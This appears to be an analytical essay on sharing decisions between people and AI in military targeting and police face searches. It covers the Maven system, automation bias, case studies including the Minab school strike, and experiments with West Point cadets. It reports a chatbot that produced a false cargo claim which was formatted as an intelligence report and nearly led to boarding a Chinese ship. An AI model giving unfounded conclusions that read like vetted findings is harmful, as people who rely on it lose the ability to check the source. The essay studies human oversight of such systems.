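# Dividing decisions between people and AI in defence and law enforcement

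## What is a human-AI decision loop, and where do armed forces and police use one?

A human-AI decision loop is an arrangement in which people and software share the work of making repeated decisions, with each result feeding into the next decision. Armed forces use them to find and strike targets and to plan supplies. Police use them to identify people by their faces. The software is usually a decision-support system, which filters, ranks or recommends, and leaves a person to accept or reject the result. The person who receives its output, such as an intelligence analyst, a targeting officer or a detective, is called the operator. Operators often pass the output up to someone else, so the person who approves the decision may not be the one who looked at the evidence.

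Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, count as decision support only those cases where a human uses an AI system to make a decision. This excludes the final guidance of a missile or the control of a drone swarm. It includes mapping enemy forces, spotting odd ship movements, matching weapons to targets, planning for mass casualties and forecasting political unrest. They are much warier of forecasts about human behaviour than of mapping enemy forces. Even weather, which obeys well-understood physical laws and is recorded by instruments everywhere, can be forecast reliably only about a week ahead.

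### Observe, orient, decide, act

The usual vocabulary for the loop comes from Boyd, a US Air Force fighter pilot who became a strategist. *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (Boyd, 2018), a set of his briefings that Air University Press published two decades after his death, divides the loop into observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Grant Hammond, who edited the briefings, explains the steps in an appendix. Observing means scanning the surroundings for threats and opportunities. Orienting means using experience, education and cultural habit to make sense of those observations and arrive at a set of possible responses. Deciding means choosing one of them. Boyd treated that choice as a hypothesis and the action as its test, so the outcome becomes something new to observe.

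In Boyd's own sketch of the loop, lines run from orientation directly to action and back to observation, as well as from each step to the next. The familiar circle of four arrows omits these extra lines. Boyd never drew that circle, and Hammond thinks it badly oversimplifies the idea. A practised pilot can act without a separate moment of deciding, and what the pilot already believes influences where the pilot looks. Orientation therefore determines much of what people tend to credit to the decision, so software that does part of the orienting also influences the decision, whoever makes it.

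Boyd's followers also adopted his aim of getting inside the enemy's decision cycle, which is much of the reason commanders are attracted to AI. Hammond describes this as controlling tempo, which includes slowing things down as well as speeding them up, though slowing down gets less attention.

Two further terms describe the person's role. With a human in the loop, the system acts only after a person approves the action. With a human on the loop, the system proceeds unless a supervising person stops it, so it acts even if that person does nothing.

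### From sensor data to a strike

*AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo on military risk by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, follows an invented target through the process. Analysts ask the system to find and rank targets in an area. It combines intercepted conversations between enemy commanders, satellite images of concealed vehicles and social media posts by civilians who have noticed troops nearby. The analysts get back a ranked list, with a confidence level, sources and an estimate of the harm to civilians for each target.

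A targeting analyst picks a target and asks for ways to strike it, and the system pairs available aircraft or other platforms with munitions. The analyst then learns that the target is preparing to move and asks again, this time allowing only forces already in position. The new plan uses a munition with a larger blast radius and includes a new estimate of civilian harm. The authorising commander and a military lawyer weigh the chance that the target escapes against the added risk to people nearby.

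The commander still has a real and hard decision to make, but the same software identified the target, chose the weapons and estimated the harm. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that such systems structure the decision before the human enters it. The commander could ask for independent verification, which means checking the recommendation against evidence the system did not use, but there may not be time because the target in this example is about to leave.

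The invented case closely resembles a working product, the Maven Smart System, which Palantir supplies to the US military. The system brings data from many sensors and intelligence sources onto one map. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated it in March 2026. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) describes how a few mouse clicks turn an object on the map into a "detection", which then moves into a workflow. The system proposes courses of action and helps officials work out which asset should strike. A person selects an approach and moves on to the strike from the same screen, where commanders used to consult eight or nine systems. Afterwards, according to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026), the software can go through the damage reports and produce new target lists within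 minutes. The force therefore also learns from its strikes partly through the software.

### From a face image to an arrest

A police face search follows a similar sequence, usually more slowly. A detective has a picture of an unknown suspect, such as a frame from a shop's camera. Police staff crop it and submit it as the probe image. The software locates the face, converts it into a string of numbers called a template, and compares that template with those of known people. The database may hold photographs from custody records, driving licences or, in some commercial products, the web. The software gives each comparison a similarity score and returns the highest-scoring candidates in order.

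A similarity score is the algorithm's measure of how alike two images are, not the probability that they show the same person. A search set to return twenty candidates will return twenty even if the suspect is not in the database.

If a force employs a trained examiner, the examiner compares the leading candidates with the probe image and sends the detective one name or none. Police policies commonly treat that name as a lead, so the detective must find other evidence to justify an arrest, such as phone location records, a fingerprint or a receipt. A colleague's second look at the same two photographs, however careful, is not independent verification. If the evidence seems sufficient, the detective makes an arrest or applies for a warrant from a judge, who relies largely on the detective's written account.

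Some British police forces also use face recognition live. Cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist, and an officer in the street has moments to decide whether to stop someone. In an ordinary search of a stored image, the detective often has days, so lack of time is a much weaker explanation for a missing check in such a search than in a strike on a moving target.

### Four stages, each with its own degree of automation

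Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) described such arrangements more exactly by sorting the functions a machine can take over into four classes: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. These correspond roughly to Boyd's four steps. Separating the classes lets a designer automate each one to a different degree.

The model draws its degrees of automation from a ten-level scale in Sheridan's earlier work with William Verplank. At level one the computer gives no help. Over the next three levels it offers a full set of options, then narrows them to a few, then suggests one. At level five it carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level six the person has a limited time to veto before it acts, and at level ten it acts without regard to the person. Human in the loop, in the sense of approving a machine's proposal, corresponds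 to level five, and human on the loop to about level six.

| Stage | Strike on a target | Search of a stored face image |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Software gathers drone video, satellite images and intercepts | People choose the probe image; the database already exists |
| Analysing information | Software detects objects, ranks targets and estimates civilian harm | Software scores and ranks candidates; an examiner may compare the best ones |
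| Selecting a decision | Software proposes a weapon and a plan; a commander approves or refuses | A detective decides, with a judge if there is a warrant |
| Acting | Crews launch weapons, which may guide themselves to the chosen target | Officers make the arrest |

When officials promise a human in the loop, they mean that a person will be involved in the step from selecting a decision to acting on it. They don't specify how much of the work of collecting and analysing the information software has taken over. A commander may be able to veto any strike and still have no practical way of knowing which buildings the software passed over, or why it ranked one above another.

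A high level of automation can be the right choice. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of F/A-18 jets launching from an aircraft carrier. The Navy instructs pilots to keep their hands off the control stick during the catapult launch, because the flight computer sets the angle needed to clear the deck and a pilot's corrections make a crash more likely. The pilot watches and remains responsible. However, the launch is a narrow physical task with a clear measure of success, unlike deciding whether a building is still a barracks. Parasuraman and colleagues warn more generally that automation changes what people do instead of simply replacing them, and can create new demands for coordination. For example, an analyst who no longer searches video for vehicles must instead judge when the software's search has gone wrong.

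### Relying too much, or too little

People can fail at that new job through automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or on the absence of an alert, more than the machine's accuracy warrants. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) divides the resulting mistakes into two kinds. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, as when an officer approves a strike on a misidentified building because it appeared on the list. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine raised no alert, as when an analyst overlooks a missile launcher that the software did not mark.

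The bias can occur without AI, and even when people have more than a few seconds to think. Kahn and colleagues cite the British Post Office, where a faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters. Those in charge found it easier to believe that hundreds of sub-postmasters were stealing than that the software was faulty, despite substantial evidence that it was.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even when it is more reliable than the alternative. Kahn and colleagues discuss a related case, in which bias against the automation caused harm aboard a warship with the US Navy's Aegis combat system. An override, meaning a person's decision to reject or change the machine's recommendation, is therefore not in itself a sign of good judgement. The aim is appropriate reliance, which means following advice when it is right and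 rejecting it when it is wrong. This is harder than simply trusting or distrusting the machine.

### How widely the US military uses Maven

The system began in 2017 as Project Maven, an effort to detect and track objects in surveillance footage. Stanley's case for it was that people who stare at a screen for 16 hours get tired and distracted, and miss things. A $480 million contract with Palantir in May 2024 initially covered five of the US military's combatant commands, the headquarters that run its operations. A year later the Pentagon raised the contract's ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion. By March 2026 every combatant command was using Maven, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

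On March 9, 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a program of record by the end of September. According to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026), this status gives Maven a dedicated line in the defence budget and a place in the five-year spending plan. One analyst called it as permanent a position as a program can get. Tens of thousands of people already had access to Maven. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University told the outlet that it had lacked formalised training because it was not yet a program of record.

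The Maven Smart System had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September, according to James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). On October 1 the Marine Corps began opening accounts to authorised personnel at every level (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*). The Coast Guard also wants the system.

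Much of that growth came with the war on Iran, which the United States began on February 28, 2026 under the name Operation Epic Fury. By the White House's count, US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, and Stanley credited Maven with helping them do it. That averages about 340 targets a day, or one every four minutes. Many teams can work in parallel, and planners can prepare targets before a war starts, so the average doesn't show how long anyone spent on a target. Measuring scrutiny would require knowing how many officers reviewed the targets and what share they rejected. Critics blamed overreliance on AI for errors in the campaign, though when Klare wrote in May it was still unclear whether AI played any part in the strike on a school in Minab.

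The software inside the loop also changes. Klare reports that in late 2024 Maven gained Claude, a language model from Anthropic, which let commanders generate target lists by type and rank them by importance. The government later barred Anthropic from military work after the company refused to support autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by September 2026 the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work to other suppliers. An operator who has learned where one model tends to err may have to learn this again for the next model.

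### What a formal approval leaves open

"Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot," Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said in a March 2026 video that DefenseScoop reported. A former senior defence official also rejected the idea that AI was running the war. Both statements may be true, but they would show only that a person with authority consented to each strike, not how much thought that person gave it.

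A record of approval may not show how carefully an officer checked a target. One officer might notice that the imagery is eight months old and ask for a newer picture before approving, while another might approve on seeing a high confidence level. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, whom Klare quotes, fears that approval could become "a mere formality". Kahn thinks that the phrase "human in the loop" creates a false sense of security, but she is more hopeful about the remedy, because armed forces can train and test their users and set their procedures to a degree that few other organisations can.

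Counting how often officers reject the software's recommendations doesn't show whether they are checking them. If officers reject two in a hundred, the software may have been right the other ninety-eight times, or the officers may have stopped checking. To tell which, someone has to find out independently how many of the hundred were wrong.

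## What has gone wrong in military decisions shared with machines?

After an accident, outsiders can sometimes compare what a machine showed with what was true, which they can't do from a record of approvals. In four cases involving US forces, people and machines failed together in different ways. Official reviews established the main facts of the two older cases. The other two date from 2026, and their details are less certain because most public information about them comes from unnamed officials who spoke to journalists.

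### USS Vincennes, 1988

On July 3, 1988, during the Iran-Iraq war, the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes mistook Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner crossing the Persian Gulf, for an Iranian fighter and shot it down, killing nearly 300 people. Vincennes was one of the first ships to carry Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and guides the ship's missiles towards them. According to the analysis that Kahn and colleagues cite, Aegis worked correctly and identified a civilian aircraft climbing after take-off. But the crew reported a military aircraft descending, as an attacker might.

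The crew had reasons to expect an attack. Vincennes was already fighting Iranian ships, intelligence pointed to an assault that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, USS Stark, the year before. The crew also had very little time, since the airliner's whole flight lasted about seven minutes. The failure was in interpretation, since the correct information was on board but the crew acted on something else.

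Kahn and colleagues present this as a case of bias against automation, but the evidence for that is rather thin. They write that the crew did not seem to recognise what Aegis was showing, and people can hardly distrust information they haven't taken in. If the sailors saw the correct altitude and rejected it, the Navy should have taught them to trust Aegis more, but if stress and expectation led them to misread it, a clearer display would probably have done more good.

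Navy practice already gave people a large share of the work of identifying radar tracks. Several trained officers and sailors take part, even when Aegis could do it automatically. A 1991 Navy training manual, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, warns that friend-or-foe equipment, which sends a radio query to an aircraft and listens for a coded reply, may be malfunctioning. If no reply comes, the manual advises getting as many air units as possible onto the contact to verify independently what it is. If time is short, the crew must assume that the contact is an enemy, which pushes them towards firing.

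Crews can still lose track of what is around them. In December 2024 another cruiser, USS Gettysburg, shot down a US Navy F/A-18. Navy investigators quoted by The Washington Times (2025) found that the captain had "low situational awareness" and that the team in the ship's combat information centre could not help him regain it. The investigators called the decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent".

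### Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003

Patriot is a ground-based system that tracks and shoots down incoming aircraft and missiles. It is the Army's closest equivalent to Aegis, and Kahn and colleagues find the two very similar, function by function. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot identifies and ranks threats, with a human in the loop. In automatic mode, it fires at anything that meets set criteria, with a human on the loop.

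Patriot was involved in three friendly-fire incidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In two of them, the system misclassified coalition aircraft, and three people died. In the third, US forces mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site. In at least some of these incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode, and a human operator approved firing on an aircraft that the system had misidentified. This was an error of commission, the opposite of what happened on Vincennes.

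In 2005, the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance. According to a summary by Kahn and colleagues, the board found that a series of human and machine failures had coincided, each of which another safeguard might have caught. It judged the displays and software badly suited to the mission, along with the protocols and the whole philosophy of operation.

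The Army preferred automatic mode because it was faster. In its 2002 guidance, it made that mode the default and warned that operators would have very limited time to decide when facing a ballistic missile. Critics of the training thought it emphasised rote drills over judgement. Patriot also had a good reputation from the 1991 Gulf War. From all this, operators learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. That habit may be sensible against a real ballistic missile, since hesitation can kill the people the missile is aimed at. But when the system mislabels a friendly aircraft, the same habit removes the pause in which someone might notice the mistake.

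Kahn and colleagues quote a researcher who concluded that a semi-automatic system with inadequately trained staff is in practice fully automatic. That slightly overstates the case, because the operator could still have refused. But the training rewarded speed and the display offered little reason for doubt, so such an operator seems to have had little basis for refusing.

Patriot and Aegis are similar enough to be worth comparing. The Army relied more on the system and the Navy more on the sailor, and each had the kind of accident one would expect from its choice. This makes it plausible that training and procedure affect which kind of error people make. The comparison supports little more than that, because the accidents were few and happened fifteen years apart, in different wars and against different threats. Both services have also used their systems for decades, mostly successfully.

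A friendly-fire incident in Kuwait in 2026 may resemble the 2003 shootdowns. The United States and Kuwait acknowledged the incident, and most observers attributed it to a Kuwaiti-operated Patriot. But according to New Lines Magazine, anonymous sources blamed a Kuwaiti fighter jet, so the incident is weak evidence about Patriot until investigators publish a cause.

### The Minab school strike, 2026

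On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a US strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in the south of the country. The school was next to a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once belonged to it. The New York Times (2026) verified a video of a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the compound that day.

Counts of the dead in the Minab strike differ. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults killed, according to Cohen's July CNN story, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. A UN mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Bloomberg's investigation put the number of children killed at 123 or more.

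#### A note in the wrong system

Satellite images showed that the building's use had changed. Separate entrances were added between mid-2015 and early 2016, according to a Washington Post analysis of the images, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). An outdoor play area appears on Google Earth from 2017.

An American intelligence analyst also noticed changes at the site and flagged them in 2019. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that this made no difference because the analyst's digital tool had no link to the official database from which the military develops its targets. People reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the database. It still listed a naval facility, and the imagery was seven years old.

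That database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on data entered by hand. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and Congress's audit office had pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB.

One person in the system knew, or at least suspected, but the people approving the strike didn't, although they did have a more general warning. According to Cohen, senior commanders bypassed alerts in critical databases warning that the intelligence on potential Iranian targets was severely out of date. Two sources told CNN that the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. If this is right, it weakens the defence that nobody could have known, because the alerts were reason enough to check the target again, even for a commander who didn't know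 the building was a school. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that relying on such old data was a failure to take all feasible precautions.

#### A thousand targets in a day

The school was a fixed site, so in one sense the military had years to get this right. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes the normal procedure for a target chosen in advance. Military lawyers scrutinise the list, and human reviewers recheck each target in the last 24 to 48 hours. A reviewer who notices something odd can ask for software to compare older and newer satellite images. It is unclear whether anyone asked for that at Minab.

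The pressure came from the number of targets. US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI* cites Washington Post reporting that planners had also added hundreds of locations to the lists of potential targets in the preceding weeks, though it is unclear whether the school was among them. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that forces use these systems mainly to generate as many high-value targets as they can.

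Even so, the workload doesn't look impossible. If each of 1,000 targets needed an hour of an analyst's time, 42 people working twelve-hour shifts could finish in two days. The hour is an assumption, and a difficult site might need much longer. But the estimate suggests that a shortage of trained people, and of willingness to wait for them, was as much the problem as a shortage of time.

Staffing was poor. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led Project Maven in its early years, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career over two decades of counterterrorism. By 2017 he could barely find people to fill the posts. The later internal review also cited staffing cuts, and the office responsible for protecting civilians had lost much of its staff.

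A further, optional step called target vetting checks whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. One former senior intelligence official thought it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting on the first day of a campaign, but it is unclear from The Decoder's account whether Central Command used it.

#### Two accounts of what AI did

The first explanations blamed people. In March, officials told The New York Times that the strike probably resulted from a common kind of human error in wartime. Albergotti's sources, who were former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, agreed. They thought the compound was probably on a list that Central Command had maintained for decades, whereas the military used AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets. A reviewer who compared the incorrect record with equally old pictures had little reason to doubt it.

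Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, compares Minab with two earlier American strikes in Afghanistan. One hit a medical facility in 2015 and killed at least 42 people, and the other killed ten civilians in 2021 after US forces misidentified them. Both happened years before Maven included a language model, so the military can make this kind of mistake without one.

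In September Bloomberg gave a different account, citing officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. It reported that over-reliance on AI had contributed to the strike, along with flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and the staffing cuts. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a newsletter openly hostile to the Trump administration, relays these findings and adds that the military relied on the AI system for work that used to take human analysts hours. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target.

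The two accounts conflict less than their headlines do. People can compile a list over decades, and software can then rank the entries and recommend some of them. In that case, people made the original error, and the software repeats it in what looks like a new endorsement. The remaining dispute is whether the recommendation led anyone to skip a check.

If Maven replaced hours of analysis, it may have removed the step in which an analyst would have looked at a recent picture. But people had already reviewed this building several times without correcting the record, so another human review of the same record might have changed nothing. David Petraeus, the retired general, said on October 23 that he believed a human made the final decision, but we would expect that under either account.

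Albergotti goes further and argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, since even an internet search could have turned up the school. That may be true of a system set up to search for schools, but Maven, as the military used it that day, might not have noticed. According to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times cites, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Those figures are old, and recognising a vehicle is a different task from noticing that a barracks has become a school, so they don't show whether Maven would have caught the error.

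On present evidence, the error began with an outdated record that people failed to correct. AI may well have contributed by letting the military prepare so many targets so quickly. Establishing the cause more firmly would require records of what officers saw on the screen, especially whether it showed the warnings about old data, and how long anyone looked at it.

#### An unpublished inquiry

Those records may exist, but the Pentagon had still not published its inquiry on October 23, according to EconoTimes. A lack of early evidence doesn't explain the delay. A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been struck. Cohen reports that within a week of the strike, analysts had finished the first two stages of the battle damage assessment, the standard review of what a strike hit and what it did, and that these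 stages indicated the US was responsible.

The third stage, a fuller review of all the intelligence, had not begun by early July. CNN's sources considered this unprecedented for such a prominent strike, but one US official said an independent investigation was meant to replace the review. The investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April, and the official attributed the further delay to years-old failures that needed more examination.

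Meanwhile, Central Command gave only a handful of officers access to the interviews with the people involved. CNN's sources thought that commanders who were still striking Iran could have used the interviews to avoid similar mistakes. The last part of the decision loop, learning from the result, therefore also seems to have failed, and software did not cause that failure.

### A report about a Chinese ship, 2026

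In the spring of 2026, during the same war, an intelligence report circulated in the US military with the claim that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the episode for CNN in September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing four people familiar with it.

*AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (Ynet, 2026) traces the claim to an analyst at Special Operations Command who asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other emissions) and produced a false conclusion about the cargo. The analyst didn't notice the error, used AI again to put the findings into the standard format of an intelligence report, and sent the report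 out.

That second use may have done as much harm as the first. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) points out that the familiar format apparently made the analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. Producing a properly formatted report used to take some work, so the format was weak evidence that a person had thought about the contents. A chatbot can produce the same format without that thought. The officers who read the report had no obvious sign that its central claim was a chatbot's inference.

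Commanders accepted the report and prepared to intercept the ship. Armed personnel were getting ready to board and military aircraft were in the air when officials examined the underlying intelligence more closely. They discovered that the analyst had used a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo, and they called off the operation. One source told CNN that the report had "almost started a war".

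This is the only one of the four cases in which a human check stopped the action. The check came very late, and the accounts don't explain what prompted it. If a rule required someone to trace the claim to its source before a boarding, the safeguard worked. But if the check happened only because an officer felt uneasy, another officer might not have made it. The military had time to launch aircraft and assemble a boarding party, so it presumably also had time to ask for the original manifest at the start.

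The story calls for some caution because CNN couldn't establish what the ship was really carrying, and it is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The Pentagon didn't respond to CNN's questions. *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, in The Maritime Executive, reports that CNN's sources also said comparable errors had happened before and that the services had no joint guidelines for catching them. The Pentagon's principles require military AI to be traceable, but this does little to help commanders who don't know they have anything to trace.

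### Where each loop broke

| Case | What the machine produced | Time for a check | Where the loop broke |
|---|---|---|---|
| USS Vincennes | Correct data: a civilian aircraft, climbing | Minutes | The crew misread or overlooked the data |
| Patriot | Wrong identification of friendly aircraft | Very short | Operators confirmed the wrong identification |
| Minab | Reportedly, a recommendation of a site with an outdated record | Years to correct the record; a day or two for the final review | The analyst's note never reached the database, and commanders bypassed warnings |
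| Chinese ship | A false claim about cargo | Long enough to launch aircraft | The analyst passed on the claim unchecked; officials caught it before the boarding |

The problems in these cases began before the decision, when people and machines were gathering and interpreting the information for it. A person could have refused in every case, so the lack of a veto doesn't explain any of them.

No single instruction about trust would have prevented all four errors. Telling people to trust the machine less might have helped the Patriot operators and the analyst with the chatbot. On Vincennes it could have made things worse, because the machine was right. At Minab it would have helped little unless it also led someone to look for newer evidence, because the people and the software seem to have relied on the same outdated record. Checking a recent photograph might have saved the school, just as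 checking the original intelligence stopped the boarding.

Accidents like these show that a failure is possible, but not how often it happens. They come to light because people died or nearly started a war, while nobody writes about an officer who rejects a bad recommendation or accepts a good one. The more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war would make a large sample, but the Pentagon has not published how many were based on wrong information, or a comparable count for targets that people selected without AI. We therefore can't tell from Minab whether Maven made such errors more or less common. Experiments can get closer to a rate, because the researcher decides in advance which advice will be wrong.

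## Do soldiers trust AI advice too much or too little?

Soldiers sometimes trust AI advice too much and sometimes too little, but in recent experiments soldiers and cadets more often hesitated to follow a machine's advice than deferred to it. Older experiments had led people to expect the opposite. Much of the difference arises because the researchers measured different things.

Older studies mostly found over-reliance. In 2004 Mary Cummings, an engineer and former Navy pilot, published tests of software for redirecting Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight. More automation did not always lead to better decisions, and she saw signs of automation bias. Rovira and colleagues (2007) gave 18 people a simulated targeting task, with help from software that sometimes erred. When the software was usually right, its errors harmed performance more if it recommended a decision than if it only organised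 the information. Holbrook and colleagues (2024) asked volunteers to tell enemies from civilians in simulated drone strikes. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, the volunteers usually changed their minds, including about decisions to kill.

The images in that last experiment left people unsure of what they had seen, so it was reasonable for them to take some advice. The volunteers were also not soldiers, and people who knew more about AI or war might have responded differently.

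### Does knowing about AI help?

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied the effect of knowing about AI in an experiment with 9,000 adults from nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and used features such as the wing tips and tail to decide whether each aircraft belonged to their own armed forces or to an adversary. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten real rounds in which part of the aircraft was obscured and they had 10 or 7 seconds to answer.

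In most rounds, the person gave an answer, received a suggestion, and could then keep or change their answer. The suggestion came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers described this adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing. They randomly varied the adviser, the description, and whether the suggestion was correct. In about one round in nine, they gave no suggestion.

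Horowitz and Kahn expected reliance on AI to rise and then fall as people learned more about it. They based this on the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. They scored each person's AI background using quiz questions, exposure to the topic, and experience with programming and AI tools. As expected, people with the lowest scores changed their answer after advice from the algorithm an estimated 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those in the middle of the range and 16% for those at the top.

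Few respondents scored near the top of the 0-to-1 scale, though. Three-quarters scored below about 0.31, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions correctly. The curve also counts every change of answer, whether to a right answer or a wrong one, so it shows who was most open to advice. The idea that 25% is too much and 16% about right comes from the theory.

There is some reason to doubt that idea. On average, people got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, close to the 2.5 expected by chance. Someone who is nearly guessing has little to lose by following a well-tested algorithm, so the people who changed their answers most may have been the sensible ones. The suggestions were in fact right only half the time, but people could not have known this from the description of the algorithm.

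People followed a fully trained analyst somewhat more often than a fully tested algorithm, but when the adviser was still being trained or tested, they followed the algorithm more. Perhaps they assumed that even unfinished software would do better than a beginner.

### The same test at West Point

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment in May 2025 with cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers. They emailed 529 students on a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the survey for a small amount of course credit. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

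The error counts cover only the easier rounds with advice from the algorithm. In the harder rounds one feature was completely hidden, so nobody could check the advice by eye. Cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did, but the two groups appeared to reject correct advice equally often.

| | West Point cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Counted trials | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
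| Classed as rejecting correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Modelled rate of following advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The 3.9% and 9.0% understate how easily bad advice misled people, because they include trials in which the algorithm was right and there was no wrong advice to follow. Kahn and colleagues got a better measure of this risk from a regression on only the trials with wrong advice, 870 across both groups, adjusting for age, sex, AI background, trust in AI and practice scores. They estimated that wrong advice misled cadets 8.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and young civilians 18.2% of the time (15.0% to 21.3%), so the gap between the groups was still large.

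#### Did cadets really reject correct advice?

The figures for rejecting correct advice have a more serious problem. According to the paper's text, a trial counted only if the algorithm contradicted the person's first answer, but the totals don't fit that rule. The 236 cadets did five easier rounds each, or 1,180 in total, and the algorithm advised them in about 44% of rounds. That makes about 519 trials, almost exactly the 516 in the paper. The public's total also matches the number of easier rounds in which the algorithm gave them advice. If the researchers had counted only contradictions, both totals should have been much smaller.

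The most likely explanation is that the study counted a trial as a rejection whenever the algorithm was right and the person did not change their answer. A cadet who correctly identified an enemy aircraft, then saw that the algorithm agreed, would be counted as rejecting its advice.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. If the algorithm was right in half of the 516 trials, cadets kept their first answer in 229 of those 258. Suppose their first answers were right 77% of the time, as in the practice rounds. They would then have agreed with the algorithm in about 199 of those trials and disagreed in 59, rejecting its correct advice in about 30 of the 59, or half. If time pressure cut their accuracy to 60%, they would have rejected correct advice in 74 of 103 disagreements, or 72%. For the public, whose practice score was 52%, the same calculation gives about 80%.

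These percentages depend on guesses about the first answers, so they are not findings. But they show that 44.4% is not a usable estimate of how often cadets reject good advice, and that the groups could really differ despite their near-identical figures. A recount of the real disagreements would settle both questions. Even then, as Kahn and colleagues acknowledge, a cadet who keeps an answer may be confident in it rather than distrustful of the algorithm.

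#### What might explain the cadets' results

The cadets did respond sensibly to how much testing the adviser had undergone. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had been extensively tested as when it was still in testing, while the young civilians responded almost the same way in both cases. Whether the adviser was a person or an algorithm made little difference to the cadets.

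Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training in decision-making and AI may explain the cadets' better results, though they don't claim to have proved it. But the cadets were also much better than the civilians at telling the aircraft apart, so they had good reason to stick with their answers. The regression controls for practice scores, so skill probably isn't the whole explanation. The groups differed in makeup too. The cadets were mostly men at one American institution, whereas the civilians came from nine countries and 57% were women.

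The difference in survey dates is harder to allow for. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time many people had used chatbots and seen them make mistakes. Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap doesn't matter because identifying an aircraft requires no knowledge of technology, but people's willingness to take advice from AI may still have changed in those three years. On balance the civilians thought AI more accurate than humans, while the cadets leaned slightly the other way. This could be the effect of military education, or of three more years of experience with AI. A regression can't separate the two, because the civilians and cadets were never surveyed in the same year.

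### Approving a strike

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, studies a task that is closer to deciding whether to kill people than identifying an aircraft in a picture is. They built a replica of a real AI system for military targeting and used it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants decided whether to approve strikes, using information from either the AI system or human intelligence officers.

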